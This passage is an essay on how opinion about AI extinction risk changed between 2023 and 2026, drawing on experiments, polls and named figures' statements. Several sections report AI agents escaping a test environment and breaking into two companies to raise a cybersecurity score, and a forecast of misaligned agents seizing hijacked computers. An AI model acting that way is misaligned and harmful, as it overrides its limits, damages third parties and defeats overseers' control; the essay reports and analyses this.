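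The first group did not, on the whole, become less worried about immediate harms, contrary to what we would expect if extinction talk distracts people. In the first experiment, headlines about extinction raised people's belief that AI could cause existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and their belief that it could cause immediate harm by 0.18 points. The third experiment confirmed the first effect but provided only weak evidence of the second. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

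One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But the effect narrowly missed the usual standard of significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses, and it disappeared in the larger third experiment, so it was probably a fluke.

Participants gave existential and immediate risks about the same score for impact. This is probably because a ten-point scale cannot show that one outcome is millions of times worse than another, or because people rated the statements without picturing what they described. So the similar scores probably don't mean that participants think the end of humanity matters about as much as biased software.

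The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people forget about bias or lost jobs. They don't test the more modest complaint that extinction talk takes up limited attention in newspapers and parliaments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like descriptions of AI, likewise says that the finding counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open questions about funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Answering those questions would require tracking budgets and legislative timetables before and after 2023.

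### What can an hour of reading do?

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave people several pages to read rather than five headlines. Between January and May 2026, they paid American participants $16.50 each to answer questions about AI, read excerpts from three articles, pass a comprehension test and answer questions again. Most of the 815 people in the final sample read neutral explanations of language models or recommendation systems. Half of these neutral texts used human-like language, such as saying that models "think", and half described the same facts in mechanical terms. Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic dangers, one of which compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons.

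The human-like wording made little or no difference to people's views. This weakens critics' claim that words like "think" and "hallucinate" confuse the public about AI, though hearing such words for years might have an effect that a single session did not.

The alarming articles clearly made readers less positive about AI's impact on society and less confident that testing could make AI safe. Their views on whether AI would replace human workers barely changed. The results were too uncertain to show whether the articles affected views on the risk of humans losing control of AI, which is central to the standard warning.

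Even the clear effects warrant caution. Hou and colleagues compared readers' answers after the alarming articles with their own earlier answers, not with those of a group that had read something else. They also asked different questions about safety testing before and after the reading, which may explain some of the loss of confidence. The result for AI's overall impact is firmer because that question stayed the same, though nobody knows how long the effect lasted.

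These experiments and the Harvard talk, where the people who knew least changed their views most, suggest that warnings can make members of the public somewhat more worried within an hour. The plateau in Pew's surveys suggests that the effect doesn't simply build up, perhaps because it fades, or because people also read positive articles about AI and find chatbots useful.

### When leaders call it a hoax

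Most people have no time to assess the arguments about AI, so they may adopt the view of a politician they trust. On 14 September 2026, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. Within a week, a YouGov poll found that 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). In an Associated Press poll a few days later, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly.

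These polls do not establish that the president's remark caused this gap. YouGov had found Democrats and Republicans only five points apart on the pace of AI at the start of June, but that was a different pollster asking a different question. No poll put the same question to the same people just before and just after he spoke, and a lot of other AI news broke that month.

The parties had begun to diverge much earlier. Rutgers found that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, a month before the "hoax" remark, the figures were 44% for Democrats and 56% for Republicans, while overall confidence had hardly changed. The simplest explanation is that a Republican had become president and embraced the AI industry, so supporters of each party adjusted their view of the technology to match their view of the government.

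A 2019 experiment with American voters found that leaders can have this effect. The political scientists Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told some people that Trump supported a liberal policy and others that he supported the conservative alternative. Many Republicans moved towards whichever position they believed was his. An equivalent study of AI would give everyone the same warning and vary only who delivered it, for example a Republican senator, a company founder or a scientist who had resigned in protest.

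The president's influence has clear limits, though. Labow reports that 31% of adults approved of how Trump was dealing with AI, and that 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on it. Two weeks after Trump called the danger a hoax, more than half of Republicans still thought AI was developing too quickly. In the Rutgers survey, 57% of Republicans and 62% of Democrats wanted strict regulation of AI, even though the two groups had just swapped places on whether to trust it.

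## What has changed minds since 2023, and whose?

Polls can show that opinion has moved, but seldom why. People who change their minds in public usually give a reason, so their cases are worth examining closely. But in many apparent changes of mind, the person's view of the danger hasn't changed. A researcher who speaks up may have believed the same thing for ten years and only recently become willing to say so. A chief executive may think the danger is the same as before but want governments to respond to it differently.

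### Two pioneers in 2023

The clearest cases are still Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. In 2015 Hinton told the *New Yorker* that the kind of AI Nick Bostrom warned about would arrive "no sooner than 2070", though he already expected political systems to use it to terrorise people. In spring 2023 he left Google and told the *New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. Chatbots had impressed him, and he had come to suspect that digital systems learn in a better way than brains do, since thousands of copies of a model can each learn something different and then share it.

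Hinton was therefore rather like the hypothetical capability sceptic who thinks powerful AI is remote but puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it comes. He already largely believed that such AI would be dangerous, so his overall estimate of the risk had to rise once he thought it was close.

Bengio also changed his mind mainly about AI's capabilities. In July 2023 he told a US Senate committee that human-level AI, once thought to be decades or even centuries away, might be only years or decades away. He also wrote about how hard it is for researchers to accept that their own work might do harm. He told a Canadian parliamentary committee that "nobody has a crystal ball," according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. He argued that because researchers disagree about the possible outcomes, governments should make sure to avoid the catastrophic ones.

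LeCun had won the same prize and saw the same chatbots, but he did not change his mind, because he thought language models were a dead end. An impressive demonstration shortens someone's timeline only if they think it is a step towards what they are forecasting.

Two open statements in 2023 made the worry look widespread. In March the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking companies to pause training of models stronger than GPT-4 for six months. Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk signed it, but Hinton did not. In May the Center for AI Safety published *Statement on AI Risk* (2023), a single sentence about extinction, with Hinton's name first among the signatories. The organisers said they wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously.

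Neither list measures how many people changed their minds. Russell had been warning about AI for years. Gary Marcus insisted that language models were nowhere near AGI, but he signed the pause letter because he was worried about what people would do with the unreliable systems they already had.

### A model held back, then a break-in

At the start of 2026 Dario Amodei still criticised "doomerism", which he thought had peaked in 2023 and 2024 and often sounded like religion or science fiction. But he also thought the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

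On 7 April his company, Anthropic, announced that its new Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. It restricted access to the model. The decision resembled OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, but outsiders had to take OpenAI's word that GPT-2 was dangerous, whereas the people who maintain a published program can check whether a reported flaw exists.

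Axios credits the Mythos announcement with pushing the Trump administration to act as gatekeeper for new models. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that by late July Anthropic had suspended two newer models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had delayed the full release of another model after officials found that it had similar abilities. Mythos's abilities had changed what the government did, whatever officials believed about extinction.

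In June, Anthropic became the first frontier company to call for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to improve their score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, until then a leading advocate of rapid progress, called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally". He later said that companies might have to "pace" AI development so that society had time to prepare for what the models could do.

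Altman had signed the extinction statement in 2023, so he must already have thought AI might be dangerous before the break-in. Afterwards he became more willing to talk about slowing down. His company's conduct is harder to interpret. On 18 August it announced that it was slowing its development of new models while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). Ten days later it began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. In late September it held back a finished model.

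### One incident, two readings

People who were not alarmed by the break-in mostly accepted the facts but disagreed about what they showed. MIT Technology Review's *The AI industry has taken a doomer turn. What now?* (2026) argues that the agents' behaviour came from flawed training, not excessive intelligence. On that view, openness about what the companies are doing would improve safety more than a slowdown, which would mainly give them time to sort out their internal disorder.

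Li's *Sam Altman Suddenly Changes His Tune* (2026), written in Chinese, reports that the hosts of TechCrunch's *Equity* podcast said the agents used no new techniques, were noisy, and made little effort to cover their tracks. One host compared them to the Watergate burglars. Another said the model should never have been able to reach the internet, so the trouble began with people who had failed to secure a test site. He added that such human errors become much more dangerous if the AI is powerful and misaligned.

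Amodei (2026) anticipates these replies in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He grants that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he worries about more capable agents that behave just as badly. He thinks that within six to twelve months a group of them might be able to take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

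These two readings differ less than they seem to. "Flawed training" is much of what researchers who worry about AI mean by misalignment, and both sides think somebody at OpenAI made mistakes. They disagree about whether companies will fix such flaws before their models become much more powerful. The break-in is some evidence that they may not, because OpenAI missed warning signs for weeks, but it is weak evidence about later systems because companies now know what to look for.

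### What 1,386 employees signed

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and speed up progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed for a deliberate slowdown. Eventually 1,386 people signed, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

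Nine months earlier, hardly any company staff had signed a statement calling for a ban, for now, on developing superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute (2025) counted six current employees of Anthropic, four of OpenAI and five of Google DeepMind. None of these companies' leaders signed, though the head of the Chinese company Z.ai did. A GitHub user's copy of the list of signatories to the new statement, saved on the day the statement came out, has 533 names from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The total of 1,054 is about 70 times the 15 who had signed the earlier statement.

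Opinion inside the companies surely shifted by far less than a factor of 70. The 2025 statement called for a ban, while the 2026 one called for the means to slow down if that became necessary. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that he had talked to many of the signatories and that "they don't want a pause". Signing had also become much safer, since an Anthropic employee who signed in July was agreeing with the chief executive. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories stayed anonymous. Nearly half of the first day's names came from Anthropic, which has long attracted people who worry about AI.

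The personal comments are more informative about what changed people's minds. Matthew Rahtz, an engineer at Google, had spent three years evaluating what AI can do and still found the recent pace "a shock". Stephanie Chan, a researcher there, wrote that progress had surprised her every few months, however often she revised her predictions. People whose forecasts keep missing in the same direction should probably make larger revisions.

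Other signatories were more guarded. Laura Weidinger, also of Google, began her comment with "If it's true that AI will be as transformational as electricity", a condition that Narayanan and Kapoor could accept. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, warned that a badly implemented slowdown could make things worse. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he had signed partly because the statement would create common knowledge, which was also the purpose in 2023.

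The break-in may have persuaded some people to sign the statement, but it probably doesn't explain why the statement existed. Although many people connected the two, the text is about automated research and doesn't mention Hugging Face. The organisers would also have needed time to agree on wording across rival companies.

### A resignation, and people who had thought so all along

In early September Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026).

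He had spent about three years helping to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he objected mainly to the companies' conduct. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, he thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but were racing anyway because they believed no rival would be as careful. If he is right, estimates of the chance of catastrophe once AI is powerful should rise, because that chance depends on who is building the AI and under what pressure.

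Bode (2026) points out in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* that Coxon had been at Anthropic for "all of four months". That is a fair reason not to treat him as a senior insider, though the figure leaves out his time at OpenAI. It is harder to say whether Coxon changed his mind. He may have become more worried as he watched the models improve, or he may already have been worried when he joined and hoped Anthropic would be different.

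His colleagues' replies show even less sign of a change of mind. Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10% within a decade in a post agreeing with Coxon. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that the more senior employees were, the more worried they were, and that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Later that month Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high".

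Hubinger had been writing since 2019 about how training might produce deceptive models, and neither he nor Nanda gave an earlier number to compare with the new one. Their statements made public what some insiders believed, but they don't show that anyone had changed their mind. A figure of 10% is also not unusual, since it was the median answer in the AI Impacts survey when the question was about losing control of AI.

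Nanda spoke in a series of videos that Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit, collected from current and former company researchers. The Jerusalem Post published Reuters' report on the series as *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* (2026). An organisation that wants to warn people will film those who are worried, so the videos can't show how many of their colleagues disagree.

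Politicians did respond. Senator Bernie Sanders, who already wanted AI regulation, said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. The British minister Darren Jones said he had never thought governments should ban innovation, but that it was now clear the world needed a treaty on superintelligence, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* (2026).

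### Amodei changes his mind about time

On 12 September Amodei called for AI companies to slow down. His is the best-documented change of mind of the year, because he explained both his old view and his new one.

When people proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense, because nobody could say what researchers would do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone very well. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like learning human psychology from "experiments on bacteria". He now thinks current models are a "gold mine" for safety research, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

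He gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI progress had become drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping build the next generation of AI. The second is that the Hugging Face break-in had shown him what a large group of misaligned agents would do.

Amodei could have reached this conclusion without changing his estimate of the total risk. Suppose he put it at 20% in both 2023 and 2026. If a year's delay would have cut that by 0.1 percentage points in 2023 but would cut it by three points in 2026, then he was right to oppose a pause in 2023 and is right to want a slowdown now. These numbers are invented, but they show why a person's p(doom) is a poor guide to whether they want to slow down, since that depends on how much of the risk they expect the extra time to remove.

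He has also remained a deployment optimist. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and says he believes people can build AI safely. He proposes laws on testing, outside evaluators and "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

Critics on both sides attacked Amodei's September proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors at the time, had had two profitable quarters and was planning to sell shares. He doubts that such a company should set the pace for everyone. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, thought the plan far too weak. He summed up the companies' idea of pacing as "don't speed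 up a lot" and said anyone doing something very dangerous should just slow down.

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis backed Amodei a few months after Musk and Altman attacked each other in court. Musk had already called for a pause in 2023, so his support was not much of a change.

### The intelligence explosion becomes respectable

On 28 September a group that included OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, a co-founder of Anthropic and Hinton published a paper on recursive self-improvement. They warned that a year of progress might one day happen in weeks (Olson, 2026, *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*). They estimated that once AI matches expert researchers, a single company could run the equivalent of millions of such researchers.

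They also said this was far from certain, because a shortage of computing power, long training runs, diminishing returns or tasks that are hard to automate could each prevent it. They asked for ways to see how far companies had automated their research and to slow it down.

Hinton had already been warning about AI for more than three years, so the paper is little evidence about his views, but it is better evidence that the subject had become respectable. In 2009 an AAAI panel had been "overall skeptical" of such ideas, and Field's academic interviewees had feared that colleagues would think they were crackpots for raising them. Someone who raised them after September could cite a Turing Award winner and the chief scientist of a leading company. This makes it easier for people to express a worry they already have, which an outsider can easily mistake for new worry.

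The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, an outsider to the field, says he changed his mind about existential risk. In *Francis Fukuyama on Agentic AI and the Problem of Delegation*, he worries that people are "going to delegate too much authority to machines". His concern is what people will do with capable AI, and it would hold even if progress slowed. It also counters one of the standard reassurances, that an AI can do no harm without access, because people may willingly give it access.

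### Those who did not move

Many commentators who watched the same events were not persuaded, and some thought the insiders were selling something. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that people who say their product could wipe out humanity really mean that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. Messer, who is much more pro-business, makes nearly the same accusation, that everyone "selling you that story is selling you something". Coxon denied that his post was a "marketing stunt".

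Karpf rejects the sales theory but isn't worried either. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (Karpf, 2026), he accepts that the insiders mean what they say but says their sincerity is no reason to believe them. He thinks nearly everyone in AI safety belongs to the rationalist movement, a community that formed partly around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings.

This is a serious objection to counting signatures. If a thousand people got a belief from the same few books and friends, their agreement is much weaker evidence than that of a thousand people who reached it separately. The objection applies less well to people like Hinton, who spent decades outside that community, or to Rahtz, who was reporting what he had seen in his own tests. And the source of a belief doesn't show that it is false.

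A third group thought the alarm drew attention away from worse problems. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, says that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres and AI weapons, while executives get very rich. Bode mainly complains that American regulators no longer function. But someone worried about extinction could agree and become more worried, since slowing AI development would also require working regulators.

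In *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, a reading list for anxious friends and relatives, Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) liken the doomers to the industry's boosters because both believe that powerful, autonomous AI is inevitable. If that belief is wrong, an AI's escape from a test environment shows only that a company was careless with its software.

Jerry Kaplan told Lehmann in an interview that the public's fear came from a debate in which everybody had different interests. Sharp (2026) took a milder position in *Some of All Fears*, arguing that anxiety about AI was rational but that the public conversation in the days after Coxon's resignation had been "absurd and irresponsible".

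Political loyalty doesn't predict who changed their mind. On the day Lennard's article appeared in *The Intercept*, another left-wing publication, *The Nation*, published *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, in which Futrelle (2026) told readers to be afraid and to demand aggressive regulation.

Some of these views would be hard to change, whatever happened. Someone who thinks every warning is an advertisement can dismiss an incident that makes AI look powerful as more advertising. The claim that the break-in came from bad training and poor security is much easier to test, because it implies that such incidents should become rarer as companies fix their methods. Olson reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which their models had done something that outside evaluators would consider problematic, mostly without any known harm. That count is hard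 to interpret without knowing how many tasks the models carried out, which is an enormous number, but the share of tasks that lead to such cases over the next year or two would be informative.

### Steven Pinker's signature

On 18 November a group of well-known people published a statement saying the public must "curb Anthropic's political influence" and reject its "reckless bid for technological dominance". The Future of Life Institute (2026) sets out the case in *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement*. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, accused the company of having "two faces", because its executives warn in public about uncontrollable AI while promoting recursive self-improvement to investors as a competitive advantage.

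One of the signatories was the psychologist Steven Pinker, who had expressed scepticism about AI doomsday scenarios in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. He remained sceptical after signing, and five days later he published a very long essay against "AI doom", *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). Under the heading "Really? Really?", it quotes the passage in *AI 2027* where an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Its subtitle distinguishes AI safety from AI doom, and a person can want a company to be more careful without expecting it to end the world.

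Pinker's essay was the latest round in an argument with the blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027* who has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Alexander had challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined, saying that debates are a poor way to find the truth, and set out his arguments in an open letter. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that he had wanted the debate because he thought Pinker's writing on the subject was "dishonorable". After two months neither had visibly changed his mind, much like the participants in the eight-week study.

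The other signatories also show how little one can infer from a signature. *The Next Web* reported that they ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible. Some presumably signed because they feared the technology and others because they disliked the company's politics.

### Washington moves part of the way

On 29 September, two weeks after his "hoax" remark, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with the leading companies. Amodei writes that the accord advocated steps similar to his own proposal for outside evaluators. He also welcomes an American agreement with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

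In October the president announced a task force on AI, the *Washington Examiner* reported. In early November he told reporters that he didn't "mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported, though he also said that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management.

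The administration therefore changed its policy more than its stated beliefs. It had been restricting powerful models since before the "hoax" remark, and Trump never said he had come to think extinction was likely. Officials can have ordinary national security reasons for wanting control over a model that breaks into computers. Company lobbying, worried voters and the approaching midterm elections could also explain the softer language, and nobody outside the White House can say how much each contributed.

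### Which news moved whom?

If the two-question account of AI risk is right, capability sceptics should worry mostly about what AI systems achieve, and deployment optimists mostly about failures to control them. The table sorts the individual cases by the reason each person gave.

| Who | What they pointed to | What moved |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton and Bengio, 2023 | Chatbots better than they had expected | Capability |
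| Altman, July 2026 | The Hugging Face break-in | Willingness to slow down; perhaps danger |
| Rahtz and Chan, July 2026 | The pace of progress | Capability |
| Coxon, September 2026 | The companies' conduct | Unclear, since his earlier view is unknown |
| Hubinger and Nanda, September 2026 | No new event | No known change |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Faster AI research and the break-in | Both, and the value of extra time |
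| Fukuyama | How much people will delegate to AI | Danger |
| Pinker and Kaplan, autumn 2026 | Nothing that persuaded them | Neither |

Altman and Amodei fit the prediction about optimists fairly well. Both expected very capable AI, and both became more willing to slow down after a failure of control. Hinton and Bengio fit the prediction about sceptics, though they were milder sceptics than LeCun or Marcus.

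The achievements of 2026 should have produced many more cases like theirs, but they are hard to find. LeCun has shifted his argument towards the physical world. Narayanan now makes an exception for fully automated self-improvement but remains unworried about most other risks. The forecasters who shortened their timelines most sharply in November were already among the most worried. Some sceptics who were wrong about capability have probably responded by deciding that the danger is smaller than people say. Others may have changed their minds without telling anyone, because it is embarrassing for a public figure to adopt a worry after years of mocking it.

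Public cases can give a misleading picture of how opinion is changing, because a researcher who quits in fear is more newsworthy than one who feels somewhat better. Suppose that 300 researchers became more worried in 2026 and 300 became less worried. If newspapers covered 20 of the first group and one of the second, readers would think the whole field was becoming more worried. Some people do become less worried. For example, several worried participants in the 2023 study lowered their risk estimates because governments had begun to take AI seriously.

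The events also came too close together for anyone to separate their effects. OpenAI briefed reporters on a mathematical breakthrough on 8 September, the same day that, by Huamani's account, Coxon announced his resignation. Anyone who became more worried that week might have been reacting to the mathematics, the resignation, the break-in seven weeks earlier or the worried people around them. Their own explanations help, but people are not always good at knowing what persuaded them, and they may credit a break-in over test results that accumulated gradually because it makes a better story.

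The cases are stronger evidence that company leaders changed what they were prepared to advocate. In 2023 Altman and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement about extinction but rejected a six-month pause. In 2026 both called for a slower pace, even though it could cost their companies money, while continuing to train new models.
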